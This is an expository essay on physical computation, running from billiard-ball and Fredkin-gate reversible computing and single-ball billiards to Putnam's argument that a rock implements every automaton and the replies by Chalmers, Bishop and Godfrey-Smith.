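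According to Margolus's *Physics-Like Models of Computation* (1984), the main idea of the model is that any place where balls might collide can act as a logic gate. The interaction gate is such a place and has no parts of its own. If no balls arrive, it is an empty patch of table, but it has still correctly computed that 0 AND 0 is 0. The absence of a ball can be a signal because the reader knows when a ball would have been there. The inputs and outputs are therefore facts about particular places at particular times, and someone who lost count of the time steps could not read them.

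To connect gates, the designer places fixed mirrors along the balls' paths. One mirror turns a path through a right angle. Several mirrors can shift a path sideways or lengthen it to delay a ball. In the example, the two coordinates of every ball add up to 2 at the start and to 6 at time 4, whether or not there was a collision. Balls that start with equal sums still have equal sums as they pass through further gates of the same kind, which makes the timing easier to manage.

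Paths on a flat table also have to cross, and balls that arrive at the crossing together will collide. Mirrors are placed so that the balls still come out along the right two paths at the right times. Margolus points out that the signals have then crossed although the balls have not. The web page *What is a Billiard Ball Computer?* explains that this doesn't matter, because the balls are indistinguishable and only the presence of a ball counts.

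The billiard-ball computer works only for carefully chosen starting positions. Margolus (2002), in *Universal Cellular Automata Based on the Collisions of Soft Spheres*, warns that if a designer wires two outputs together, balls can meet head-on and leave the grid. The balls still obey Newton's laws, but a pattern of 0s and 1s on the grid no longer describes them.

### The switch gate and the Fredkin gate

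The interaction gate has two input lines and four output lines, which makes it awkward to use in large circuits. With mirrors and further collisions, a designer can make a more convenient device, the switch gate. It sends a ball on the data line *x* down one path if there is a ball on the control line *c*, and down another if there isn't. Its three outputs are *c* itself, "*c* and *x*" and "not-*c* and *x*".

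The Fredkin gate goes a step further and has as many outputs as inputs. It has a control line *u* and two data lines, *x*₁ and *x*₂. If *u* is 1, the data signals go straight through. If *u* is 0, they change places. In either case, the control signal comes out unchanged as *v*:

| Inputs *u*, *x*₁, *x*₂ | Outputs *v*, *y*₁, *y*₂ |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 010 |
| 010 | 001 |
| 011 | 011 |
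| 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 |
| 110 | 110 |
| 111 | 111 |

Every row on the right is different, so the gate is reversible. Each row also has as many 1s on the right as on the left. The gate is its own inverse, since swapping two signals twice puts them back.

A Fredkin gate can be built from four switches. Two switches split *x*₁ and *x*₂ into the parts that should go straight through and the parts that should change places. The other two run backwards and join the correct parts together. The physicist Richard Feynman and Andrew Ressler found a billiard-ball version based on switches, and Norman Margolus found another that uses interaction gates directly.

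### Argument, source, result and sink

To compute AND with a Fredkin gate, the user puts *a* on the control line, *b* on *x*₁ and a constant 0 on *x*₂. If *a* is 1, the data signals go straight through and *y*₁ is *b*. If *a* is 0, they swap and *y*₁ is 0. So *y*₁ is *ab*. The gate also outputs *a* and "not-*a* and *b*", which the user does not need.

Fredkin and Toffoli name the four groups of lines at the edge of a circuit. The input lines are the argument, which carries the data, and the source, which the user feeds with constants. The output lines are the result, which carries the answer, and the sink, which carries the remaining values. These values are "garbage" because they usually depend on the argument and so can't serve as constants for the next calculation.

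With other constants, the same gate computes other functions:

| *u* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Result on *y*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | 0 | *a* and *b* |
| *a* | 1 | *b* | *a* or *b* |
| *a* | 0 | 1 | not-*a* |

In the last row, the other two outputs are both *a*, so the same arrangement copies a signal.

The user decides which lines belong to which group. An empty *x*₂ line is physically the same whether the user has decided never to put a ball there or just hasn't put one there this time. In the first case the line is part of the source and the gate computes AND, while in the second it is part of the argument and the gate does a conditional swap. Someone who wants "not-*a* and *b*" can treat *y*₂ as the result and *ab* as garbage. Under the definitions of "input" based on free variables and intervention, all three incoming lines would be inputs, because the user can put a ball on any of them.

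The gate's fixed table limits which functions the user can get by choosing lines. For instance, no choice of constant and result line will make a single Fredkin gate give the last binary digit of *a* + *b*, which takes several gates to compute.

With enough gates, however, the user can compute anything that an ordinary digital circuit can. An ordinary circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, places where a wire splits, and delays. A Fredkin gate can replace each gate or split, and extra lengths of path provide the delays. Fredkin and Toffoli demonstrate this on the two-state machine with inputs from earlier, a circuit that keeps a running sum of a stream of digits and outputs whether the sum is odd. Their gate-by-gate translation takes five time steps for each step of the original. A version they designed from scratch needs one seventh as many source and sink lines.

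### Running the circuit backwards

If every gate produces garbage, a large calculation will end with a large amount of it. Getting rid of it means erasing it, which gives off the heat that the design was supposed to avoid. A second computer used to work out what the garbage was would produce garbage of its own.

The solution is to copy the answer and then undo the calculation. Because every gate is reversible, the designer can build a mirror image of the whole circuit that turns its outputs back into its inputs. The AND example needs only three Fredkin gates:

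1. The first gate takes *a*, *b* and the constant 0, and gives *a*, *ab* and "not-*a* and *b*".
2. The second gate copies *ab*. It takes *ab* on its control line and the constants 0 and 1 on its data lines. It gives back *ab*, along with "not-*ab*" and a spare *ab*.
3. The third gate takes the three outputs of the first gate, which the copying has not disturbed, and gives back *a*, *b* and 0.

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, for example, the first gate turns 0, 1, 0 into 0, 0, 1, and the third gate turns 0, 0, 1 back into 0, 1, 0. This restores the original data and the constant 0, so the only lasting change is that a fresh 0 and 1 have become the answer and its opposite.

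The same method works for a circuit of any size that has no feedback loops. It leaves only the answer and a copy of the argument, so the amount of garbage depends on the length of the argument instead of the number of gates. For most functions, the number of gates grows exponentially with the length of the argument, so the method can greatly reduce the garbage.

A user who no longer needs the argument *x* may want to get rid of it. Fredkin and Toffoli say that "the responsibility for thus thermalizing *x* rests on the user". They add that even if no energy leaks out of the balls, a user who loses track of where some of them are has to treat those balls as heat. Whether a ball is a signal or part of the heat therefore depends partly on what the user knows.

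### Ports and initial conditions

One of the two ways to describe how data gets into the machine is to treat the circuit as open, with ports where signals enter and leave. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, compares the input end to the starting line of a horse race. The operator fires one ball across the line for each 1 in the data, all at the same moment and with the same speed, and the balls that later cross a finish line represent the answer.

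The other description treats the circuit as closed, with every output feeding an input inside it. Fredkin and Toffoli describe their computer this way when they compare it to a perfect gas in a specially shaped container. The container's shape is the hardware. The balls' initial positions and velocities are both the program and the data, and nothing enters after the start.

A ball that crosses the starting line at time 0 can also be described as already on the table at time 0. Whether it counts as an input or as an initial condition depends on whether the description includes whoever launched it. As with the warm rock in the sealed flask, Willems would say the closed machine has no inputs, while Wolpert would count its starting state as an input.

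The two descriptions stop being interchangeable when new data can arrive later. The operator of an open circuit can look at the output at time 5 and choose what to send in at time 10. A closed circuit must contain everything from the beginning, including anything that will act as the operator. Fredkin and Toffoli point out that ordinary computers still owe much of their power to running closed for long periods, repeating the same operations on data they already hold.

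A closed circuit of this kind also has to repeat itself. If it has *N* places for a signal, it has 2ᴺ possible states. Each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so every sequence of states loops back to its start. A circuit with three places has eight states, but no loop is longer than three steps, because the number of 1s never changes and at most three states have the same number of 1s. The answer to a calculation is therefore in the circuit only for part of each loop, and someone has to read it at the right moment.

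Reversibility also means that no part of such a circuit can have inputs without having outputs. Every gate has as many input lines as output lines, and every internal wire joins one output to one input. If someone cuts a closed circuit in two, each half must therefore receive as many lines from the other half as it sends.

### Computing one's own future

Fredkin and Toffoli introduce the billiard-ball model by saying that we can interpret any set of bodies that follows definite laws as performing some computation, because "it certainly computes its own future state". By this standard, the granite block computes all the time. When someone taps it, it computes the resulting vibrations.

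If "computes" means the same as "changes according to laws", the word no longer distinguishes computers from anything else. Fredkin and Toffoli don't rely on this broad meaning. They go on to say that it is very hard in general to find out how to get a desired computation from a given set of laws, if that is possible at all. They showed how to do this for colliding balls, where the designer starts with the function and works out where to put the mirrors.

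In the standard simple model of a gas, the molecules are also hard balls that collide elastically with each other and with the walls, so a gas and a billiard-ball computer follow the same laws. Predicting the gas requires every position and velocity to many decimal places, but a physicist can predict the computer just by knowing which grid points have balls and which of four directions each ball is moving in. Described this way, every collision is a simple step of logic. Ashby's pendulum had no rule at all until it was described with the right list of variables. Unlike a gas in a random state, the computer has a short list of yes-or-no variables with a rule of its own.

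This difference doesn't depend on what anyone wants from the machine. But it can't be the whole answer, because the block also has some simple descriptions with their own rules, such as one that gives only its temperature as it cools. Bennett suggests also requiring that a finite machine be able to do computations more complex than those that went into designing it. A large billiard-ball circuit can pass this test, because its builder doesn't need to foresee the path of every ball. The block with two hammers does badly, because whoever set the microphone's threshold had to work out all four cases of AND beforehand, and there are no others.

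### Errors that double

The obvious objection to the billiard-ball computer is that it would not work because nothing corrects its errors. In an ordinary computer, if a voltage is slightly too low, the next component restores it to the standard level and turns the difference into heat. The billiard-ball computer has no friction and nothing to push a stray ball back on course. Fredkin and Toffoli ask, as the last of four questions about their approach, whether the slightest noise would grow until the results were meaningless. They don't try to answer this, and note only that some real systems, such as superconducting ones, keep their signals almost entirely separate from heat.

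Bennett estimated how quickly small errors would scramble the balls' paths. Because the balls are round, a ball that arrives slightly off course leaves at a slightly wrong angle, and its error roughly doubles at each collision with another ball. Quantum uncertainty alone would give a billiard ball an error of about one part in 10¹⁵. Since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, the error would be as large as the ball's whole motion after about fifty collisions. Even with a perfect machine and a perfect launch, turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would alter the pull of gravity enough to scramble the paths within a few hundred collisions, and heat from anything closer would do so much sooner.

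The example of the stars also shows how hard it is to close a system to outside influences. Ashby was interested in systems open to energy but closed to information. The billiard-ball computer is nearly the opposite, since it needs no supply of energy but a tiny disturbance from outside can change its answer. The weather on a nearby star is therefore one of its inputs under the intervention definition. In an ordinary computer, friction wipes out small differences before they can grow, but doing so erases information.

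Someone could nudge the balls back onto the grid after every few collisions. The machine would then give off heat, though Bennett thought it might still use far less energy per step than the balls carry. He also considered square balls that always stay parallel to the walls. Their flat sides would keep errors from growing exponentially, but no atoms are square, and a larger square object would lose some energy to internal vibration in each collision. He concluded that there was no evident way to stop the balls' energy from spreading into the rest of the machine.

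Bennett instead proposed a machine driven by the noise, which he calls a Brownian computer. Random jostling moves its parts forwards and backwards through the steps of a calculation, and a weak force makes forward steps slightly more likely. The closest thing in nature is the machinery that copies genes, such as RNA polymerase, an enzyme that makes an RNA copy of a stretch of DNA. This machinery uses 20 to 100 *kT* for each unit it adds. A Brownian computer can use as little energy per step as one likes if it runs slowly enough.

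The billiard-ball computer shows that the laws of mechanics allow computing without losing information. It doesn't show that anyone could build such a machine. On a real table, the balls would deviate from the paths in the circuit diagram almost immediately.

### Balls and mirrors made of the same stuff

Margolus removed the problem of small errors by replacing the table with a cellular automaton. This is a grid of cells, each of which contains a 0 or a 1, with one rule that applies everywhere at every step. His version divides the grid into blocks of two cells by two, and the rule says what happens in a block:

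- A single 1 moves to the opposite corner.
- Two 1s on one diagonal move to the other diagonal.
- Any other block stays as it is.

For the next step, the block boundaries shift one cell across and one cell up. A single 1 then starts in the same corner of its new block as it did in the old one, so it keeps travelling diagonally.

Each of the sixteen possible blocks has a different successor, so the rule is reversible. The number of 1s also never changes. A pair of 1s, one following the other, behaves like a billiard ball. When two pairs meet, they leave on displaced paths, as colliding balls do, though with a slight delay. A square of four 1s that lies across the edge between two blocks never moves, and two of these squares side by side make a mirror. Margolus showed that any billiard-ball circuit has a counterpart in this automaton if the designer allows for the delays.

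Each cell is either 0 or 1, so there are no slight errors that could double. But if one cell is wrong, the error never goes away completely, because a reversible rule cannot turn two different states into the same one.

The automaton also removes the table's apparent distinction between hardware (the mirrors) and data (the balls), because both are now patterns of 1s that follow the same rule. An input port is just a place the designer has left clear for a pattern to arrive. A grid that starts in a random state still follows this rule, but it goes on looking random and has no obvious mirrors, signals or ports. An agent that existed as a pattern in the grid would be in Emmy's position, since it would be made of the same stuff as its surroundings.

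This version is physically flawed because it doesn't conserve momentum when two balls collide. In his later paper, Margolus replaced the hard balls with very squashy ones that take a whole time step to bounce. These balls conserve momentum, and at whole-numbered times they match a simple automaton exactly. He also showed how to compute with them efficiently without fixed mirrors.

### One ball on a curved table

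The computer that Fredkin and Toffoli designed needs a ball for every 1, so a larger calculation needs more balls. Later researchers asked whether one ball would be enough. *How Pinball Wizards Simulate a Turing Machine* (2025) traces the idea to Cristopher Moore, who suggested in 1990 that a single ball moving in three dimensions could carry out any computation. John Reif and colleagues later gave a more detailed proof. The design in the pinball paper needs only a flat table, but it replaces the third dimension with the ball's speed or with time.

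Miranda and Ramos (2026) then proved in *Two-dimensional billiards are Turing complete* that a flat table with fixed walls and one ball at constant speed is enough. They had announced the result in a December 2025 preprint. For any Turing machine, they can construct a table on which the ball's path follows the machine's calculation step by step.

A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. The first task is to store all of this in the position of one ball. Miranda and Ramos number the cells …, *t*₋₁, *t*₀, *t*₁, … and turn the tape into a number between 0 and 1:

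*x* = 2 (*t*₀/3 + *t*₋₁/9 + *t*₁/27 + …)

They then map this number into a smaller interval that depends on where the head is. If the only 1 on the tape is in cell 0, *x* is 2/3. With the head at cell 0, the formula gives 5/9, so the operator launches the ball from a point 5/9 of the way along a certain stretch of wall, at right angles to it. With the head at cell 1, the same tape gives 23/27. To move the head one cell to the right, the table has to redirect a ball from 5/9 to 23/27, and balls from all other positions in the corresponding way. Parabolic walls can do this.

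Reading the tape is harder, and requires a zigzag wall with infinitely many straight pieces, which get smaller and smaller towards two points. Each piece slopes one way if the cell under the head contains a 0 and the other way if it contains a 1, so the ball goes into a different corridor in each case. There is a corridor for every rule of the machine. The machine has to be reversible, because otherwise two different paths would have to merge into one where corridors join. Bennett proved in 1973 that every Turing machine has a reversible equivalent, so this requirement doesn't limit what the design can compute.

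If the machine halts, the ball hits a final stretch of wall at a right angle, bounces straight back, retraces its path to the start and then repeats the journey forever. If the machine never halts, the ball never repeats its path. Alan Turing showed that no method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. So there is a table for which no method can tell, for every starting point, whether the ball's path will repeat. Unlike the doubling of errors, this obstacle remains even for someone who knows the starting point exactly.

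The theorem's implications for real objects are less clear. One physical assumption in *Conservative Logic* is that a finite system can hold only a limited amount of information. The single ball breaks this assumption, because its exact position encodes the whole tape, however long the tape is. If we could place the ball only to within one part in 10¹⁵, its position would determine at most about the first 31 cells. Miranda and Ramos point out that billiards are a limiting case of smoother, more realistic systems, and they suggest that similar limits on prediction might apply to planets that nearly collide. But those systems match the billiard table only over finite times, and the theorem is about the ball's motion over unlimited time, so the suggestion needs a separate proof.

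Miranda and Ramos excluded a much easier way to get the same answers. If someone already knew which inputs make a Turing machine halt, they could place the walls so that the ball goes to one region for those inputs and to another for the rest. The ball would always end up in the right region, but the answers would have come from the person who placed the walls. To prevent this, the proof requires the ball to reproduce every step of the machine's calculation, not only its result. It also requires a procedure for writing down the exact launch point for any starting tape in a finite time. Without that second requirement, the launch point could encode the machine's entire future, and the table would only read it out.

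## The argument that a rock implements every automaton

Hilary Putnam takes a rock's history over several minutes as given, groups its states to suit whichever automaton he has chosen, and concludes that the rock implements that automaton. Miranda and Ramos excluded billiard tables whose builder already knew the answers, but Putnam's argument has no such restriction.

Hilary Putnam published the proof in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind depends only on how a thing's inputs, internal states and outputs are organised, whatever it is made of. If implementing some automaton is enough for a mind, and a rock implements every automaton, then a rock has a mind. Shagrir points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that a human brain would also implement every automaton, so each person should have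 every possible mind at once.

### Seven minutes of a rock

Putnam's first premise is that the rock is never in the same total state twice. A total state specifies the exact position and condition of everything in the rock. The rock is an open system, so light and gravity from natural clocks, such as the moving Sun and planets, keep its state slightly different from any earlier one. Chalmers accepts this premise for the sake of argument. Outside influences might occasionally cancel out, but a proof that covered only objects that never repeat a state would still cover a great many.

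Putnam next divides the period from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. Let *s*₁ be the collection of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the collection for the second, and so on up to *s*₇. Because the rock never repeats a total state, no two collections share one.

Putnam then picks an automaton. His example is the machine with two states and no inputs, which alternates between A and B. Over seven steps it should go through ABABABA. He defines a physical state *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and a physical state *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock then does what the automaton's table requires:

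| Minute starting at | Collection | Physical state | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*₁ | *a* | A |
| 12:01 | *s*₂ | *b* | B |
| 12:02 | *s*₃ | *a* | A |
| 12:03 | *s*₄ | *b* | B |
| 12:04 | *s*₅ | *a* | A |
| 12:05 | *s*₆ | *b* | B |
| 12:06 | *s*₇ | *a* | A |

Finally, Putnam argues that being in *a* causes the rock to go into *b*. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in *a* at a certain moment, and knows the conditions at the rock's boundary then. The being can work out the rock's exact total state from these facts. If it also knows the boundary conditions at later times, it can work out everything the rock does next.

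The argument does not depend on which automaton is chosen. For one that goes from A to B and stays in B, Putnam would put *s*₁ into *a* and the other six collections into *b*. For one with three states that runs ABCABCA, he would put *s*₁, *s*₄ and *s*₇ into *a*, *s*₂ and *s*₅ into *b*, and *s*₃ and *s*₆ into a third physical state, *c*. The rock goes through all three sequences in the same seven minutes, each under a different grouping.

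John Searle made a similar claim less formally in 1990, when he said that under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. A wall contains so many interacting atoms that some pattern among them should match the pattern of events in a computer running the program. In *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (2009), Norton retells the argument with a rock falling down a well, and suspects that the map from the rock to the computation would have to be as richly structured as a computer.

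Many people first object that *a* and *b* are not real states of the rock, because the total states grouped under each have nothing in common. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He also rejects the complaint that the meaning of *a* changes with time. Putnam uses the clock to pick out which total states belong to *a*, but the list then stays the same.

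### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects instead that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. A system implements an automaton only when it would go into *b* if it were in *a*, however it came to be in *a*. The rock fails this counterfactual condition in two ways.

The transitions that did occur were not reliable. If someone had opened a window at 12:03 and let in a draught, the rock would have gone through slightly different total states, which might belong to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam's omniscient being avoids this problem only because it knows the boundary conditions during the next minute. Chalmers considers this illegitimate, since the present state is supposed to determine the next one without information about the future.

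The labels also leave out any transition that the run did not use. For example, an automaton might have four states, where A and B lead to each other and C and D lead to each other. A run that starts in A never reaches C or D, so Putnam's method doesn't pair them with any states of the rock. The rock has reproduced a trace of the automaton (the sequence of states in one run), but an automaton with only A and B would produce the same trace.

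Some philosophers take "*a* caused *b*" to mean that *b* would not have happened without *a*, and they judge this by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours. Putnam rejected a related objection based on this analysis because he thought "similar" was too vague for this purpose. Chalmers answers that his condition requires the transition to occur in all, or perhaps most, situations where the system is in *a*, which doesn't involve similarity. We require the same of any law. If masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, we wouldn't call that a law of gravity.

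### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his objection doesn't apply to an object that has two simple parts, a clock and a dial. The clock goes reliably through a series of different states whatever happens around it. The dial has many possible settings and stays wherever someone puts it.

The four-state automaton shows how this works. Its states correspond to combinations of a clock reading and a dial setting:

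| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the object alternates between A and B, but it would have alternated between C and D if someone had set the dial to 2. Every transition in the automaton's table now has a reliable physical counterpart, including those that never happen. An automaton with more unused states just needs more dial settings. The last clock reading needs a successor too, so Chalmers assumes that the clock never runs out.

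Most physical objects probably have both a clock and a dial. Chalmers suggests radioactive decay as a possible clock and marks on a rock as a dial. Granite usually contains a little uranium, and anyone can draw a chalk line on it. So a granite block with a chalk line implements every finite automaton that has no inputs, which is close to Putnam's conclusion. Chalmers accepts this, but attributes it to the simplicity of these automata. Without inputs, their states just form lines that end in loops, and he thinks a structure that simple could never describe a mind.

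### Adding inputs and outputs

Putnam agreed that his result could not cover every automaton with inputs and outputs, since a rock may not have the right ones. He claimed only that if an object has the right inputs and outputs, and they depend on each other in the right way, it implements every automaton with that behaviour.

Chalmers illustrates how broad Putnam's claim is with two automata. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, outputting 0 at every step, and then outputs 0 whatever the answer. The two behave identically, so on Putnam's claim any object that implements the first also implements the second. Putnam concluded that functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways.

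Even this narrower claim fails the counterfactual condition. The earlier machine flips between A and B when it receives a 1 and stays put when it receives a 0. If it starts in A and receives 1, 0, 1, 1, it goes through A, B, B, A, B. By Putnam's method, *s*₁ and *s*₄ count as A, while *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₅ count as B. If the second input had been a 1, the machine should have gone from B back to A. But if the object's internal states follow the same sequence whatever the input, it would still have gone from *s*₂ to *s*₃, which counts as B. We can't relabel *s*₃ as A, because that would give the wrong result for the inputs that did occur.

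An object can avoid this problem if it goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Chalmers calls this an input memory. Suppose each tap on the granite block leaves a permanent scratch, long for a hard tap, which stands for 1, and short for a soft tap, which stands for 0. Over four taps there are 31 possible records, including the blank one at the start. The 16 records with an even number of long scratches count as A, and the 15 with an odd number count as B. Whatever the record so far, a hard tap switches the state between A and B, and a soft tap leaves it unchanged. This holds for all 16 sequences of four taps, not only for the one that someone performs.

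An object with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton whose input-output behaviour it shares. An object that always outputs 0 and keeps a scratch for every input therefore implements the prime tester. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but concedes that, for automata of this sort, "we are stuck with it". Two people who would behave alike in every situation would also implement the same automata if each carried a dial and a video camera to record the inputs.

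### States with separate parts

So far, each state of an automaton has been a single label with no internal structure. Chalmers instead uses combinatorial-state automata, in which a state has several components, each with its own value. The table gives each component's next value based on the current values of the components and the input. To implement such an automaton, an object must have a separate physical region for each component, and the regions must change as the table requires for every combination of values.

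A two-digit binary counter is a small example. An input of 1 flips the low digit, and also flips the high digit if the low digit was 1. An input of 0 changes nothing. As 1s arrive, the counter runs through 00, 01, 10 and 11, then returns to 00. If we treat these as four plain states, a scratched block can implement the transitions between them by the method just described.

To implement the counter as a combinatorial-state automaton, we need at least two regions. Suppose we use two blocks side by side, each keeping its own scratches from the taps. We read the low digit from the first block's scratches and the high digit from the second's. The readings are correct as long as both blocks have received the same taps.

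Suppose the first block has had one soft tap and the second has had one hard tap. The first block's record gives a low digit of 0, and the second block's count of one gives a high digit of 0, so together they represent 00. A hard tap on both should give 01. But the second block now has two hard taps on record, which we read as a high digit of 1, so the blocks represent 11. The scratches fail because nothing in the first block affects the second. In a real counter, such as a car's mileage counter, the low wheel turns the high wheel.

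Chalmers found one way to cheat this test, which is to have every region record the full contents of all the regions at the previous step. With three regions, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps, they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the object soon becomes larger than the known universe. No such object could exist in practice, but Chalmers would like a definition that excludes it in principle too. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

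He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict. Ordinary computers with virtual memory move data around, so the same component may be in different places at different times. But without some requirement of independence, a clever labelling could treat the single states of any object as lists, and the extra structure would mean nothing.

Describing a system by its components makes it harder to imitate, even when it has no inputs. The billiard-ball computer running as a closed circuit has no inputs, at least as Willems defines them, so a list of its total states is as easy to reproduce as any other loop. It is much harder to imitate when described place by place, because whether a ball appears in one place depends on whether there were balls in others.

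An object can still implement more than one automaton of this kind. Shagrir describes an electrical gate with two inputs whose voltages can be low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) or high (over 5). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes AND if we read only high voltages as 1, and OR if we read middle voltages as 1 too. Both readings satisfy Chalmers's conditions, and Shagrir shows how to build large circuits that carry out two computations at once.

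He takes this as a reason to doubt that implementing an automaton is enough for a mind, since one object might then have two minds. Chalmers is willing to accept that consequence. The result is less troubling for computation in general, because the gate doesn't compute every function. When both inputs are in the same range, the output is in that range too. Exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, turns two 1s into a 0, so the gate can't compute it under any grouping of the three ranges that is the same for inputs and outputs.

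### Branches that never run

The counterfactual condition seems strange because it makes what a machine is computing now depend on what it would have done with an input it never received. Bishop (2002) uses this objection to defend Putnam in *Counterfactuals cannot count*.

Bishop's example is a wheel that Alan Turing described in 1950. It turns by a third of a circle every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights up in one of its three positions. Each state has two possible next states if we don't know what the brake will do, but once we know that the brake is off throughout, each starting position leads to only one sequence. A car's mileage counter can reproduce that sequence if we group its readings by Putnam's method. Bishop claims only that every open system reproduces the trace of any program running on a particular input for a limited time. He thinks this is enough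 to refute functionalism about conscious experience.

Bishop imagines a robot that has experiences because of the program it runs. It looks at a red square throughout and repeatedly reports the colour. We delete one branch of the program that this run never uses, and the robot behaves exactly as before. We repeat this until the program is a single fixed sequence of instructions. If the original robot experienced red and the final one does not, the experience must have changed or faded at some stage, although we deleted only instructions that were not going to run. Bishop finds that implausible, and concludes that the final robot has the same experience, as does a rock whose states are labelled the right way.

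This is a serious argument about experience, but it does not show that unused branches are irrelevant to computing. On a day without a fire, a working smoke alarm and one with a dead battery both stay silent, but only the working one is monitoring for smoke. Chalmers grants that a similar argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin needs a full answer of its own, but holds that conditionals about what would happen are part of computational organisation. Someone who shares Bishop's intuition about the robot could keep the counterfactual condition for computation and conclude that experience doesn't depend on computation alone.

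Chalmers also told Bishop that the final robot, unlike the original, merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies by imagining that damage to the original robot's camera link leaves its image memory permanently filled with a red square. The robot can no longer respond to what is in front of it, but its program runs as usual, so its experience should be unchanged.

However, this robot's program still has all its branches. If anything changed the contents of the image memory, the robot would report a different colour. Chalmers had already discussed people whose senses have stopped working, and proposed moving the boundary inward so that stimulation of the optic nerve counts as the input. By the same reasoning, the robot's inputs arrive at the image memory. The damage has cut the robot off from the room, but its program is still as sensitive to its inputs as before.

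The last robot also differs from the rock. After we delete the unused branches, the robot's memory still drives its speech, and its parts still act on each other as the remaining program requires. A rock with Putnam's labels has no part that plays the role of the memory or the speech. Bishop gets from the robot to the rock by arguing that hardware doesn't matter as long as the computational states are the same, but whether the rock has those states is the question at issue.

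### A rock with a transducer layer

Most rocks lack the inputs and outputs that Putnam's narrower claim requires, but someone could supply them by adding transducers, which turn one kind of signal into another, as a retina or a microphone does. A system's transducer layer connects it to its surroundings. In "Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism" (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that with a suitable new transducer layer, any sufficiently complex object could behave exactly like an intelligent agent.

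Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, works through his main example, which is a bucket of water that sells Coke. An ordinary vending machine of this kind accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins and charges 15 cents. It needs three states:

| State now | After a 5-cent coin | After a 10-cent coin |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Holds 5 cents; gives nothing | Holds 10 cents; gives nothing |
| Holds 5 cents | Holds 10 cents; gives nothing | Empty; gives a Coke |
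| Holds 10 cents | Empty; gives a Coke | Empty; gives a Coke and 5 cents |

In Godfrey-Smith's version, the customer drops the coins into the bucket. Each coin leaves the water in a new state that depends on every coin before it, and each splash disturbs the air above the water in its own way. The designer has listed all these disturbances beforehand and sorted them into three groups. A device above the water detects each disturbance and, depending on which group it belongs to, gives out nothing, a Coke, or a Coke with change.

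We can do the same with the tapped block. A mechanism taps it softly for a 5-cent coin and hard for a 10-cent coin, and a microphone picks up the sound. The sound of the third tap has to depend on the first two, so a block that recovered completely after each tap would not work. Suppose, then, that every tap leaves tiny cracks that slightly alter all later sounds. The designer puts the sound of a single soft tap in the "nothing" group, the sound of a hard tap after a soft one in the "Coke" group, and so on for every possible sequence.

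A customer who puts in 15 cents gets a Coke, and the result would still have been right if the customer had used different coins. Unlike Putnam's bare rock, this apparatus meets the counterfactual condition until the designer's list runs out. The cracks are an input memory, so if we add a dial, the apparatus also implements every other automaton with the same behaviour. The rock therefore needs little organisation to have the right inputs and outputs and to implement an automaton in the sense of a mapping between states.

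It doesn't follow that the rock by itself is a vending machine. If we draw the boundary around the granite alone, its inputs are taps and its outputs are sounds, just as they were before anyone attached a dispenser. The granite keeps a record of the coins, but the list determines how the machine responds to that record, so with a differently sorted list the same granite could be part of a machine that sells train tickets at another price.

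Ordinary devices have transducers too, so needing a transducer layer doesn't disqualify the rock, but the rock's layer has to do much more. An ordinary vending machine's layer has to recognise two kinds of coin and carry out three actions, however long the machine runs. The rock's layer has to recognise a different sound for every possible sequence of coins, which means 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sounds for up to three coins and 2,097,150 for up to twenty. When the list of sounds runs out, the apparatus stops working, whereas the ordinary machine returns to one of its three states and can continue.

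In *Reduction in Real Life*, Godfrey-Smith points out that philosophers read a table like the vending machine's in two ways. Some read it as a compact summary of behaviour, which only wrong behaviour could refute. Others think it also describes the inside of the machine. The table has one state for holding 10 cents, whether the customer put in one 10-cent coin or two 5-cent coins. Someone who opened an ordinary machine might find the same lever in the same position in both cases. In the rock, they would find the cracks from either one hard tap or two soft ones, and these would have nothing in common except the designer's decision to treat them alike. The rock and its layer therefore satisfy the table on the first reading but not on the second.

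Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes the argument as aimed at functional descriptions that either apply trivially to any complex system or only describe behaviour. According to Schiller, Godfrey-Smith makes an almost identical argument against Chalmers's automata with components, so requiring a separate region for each component isn't enough to rule out the rock. Shagrir quotes Godfrey-Smith's proposed remedy, which requires that the components correspond to independent parts and that the physical states we group together be similar to each other.

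This brings back the objection to unnatural groupings that Chalmers chose not to use, and it requires a definition of "similar". Matthias Scheutz suggested choosing a physical theory, such as circuit theory, and allowing only the groupings already used in that theory. A rock might then implement a complicated automaton according to quantum mechanics but only very simple ones according to a theory of larger objects. Shagrir notes that a computer scientist can choose the theory that suits the purpose, but a functionalist explaining minds can't base the choice on anyone's purposes.

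Schiller proposes that two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without adjusting the transducer layer. This test doesn't need a general definition of similarity. An ordinary vending machine is empty after it takes a 5-cent coin and a 10-cent coin in either order. Any slight physical differences between the two resulting states don't affect later sales, so we could swap them. Schiller argues that if we swapped two such states of the bucket, the later ripples would be different and the designer would have to sort them again.

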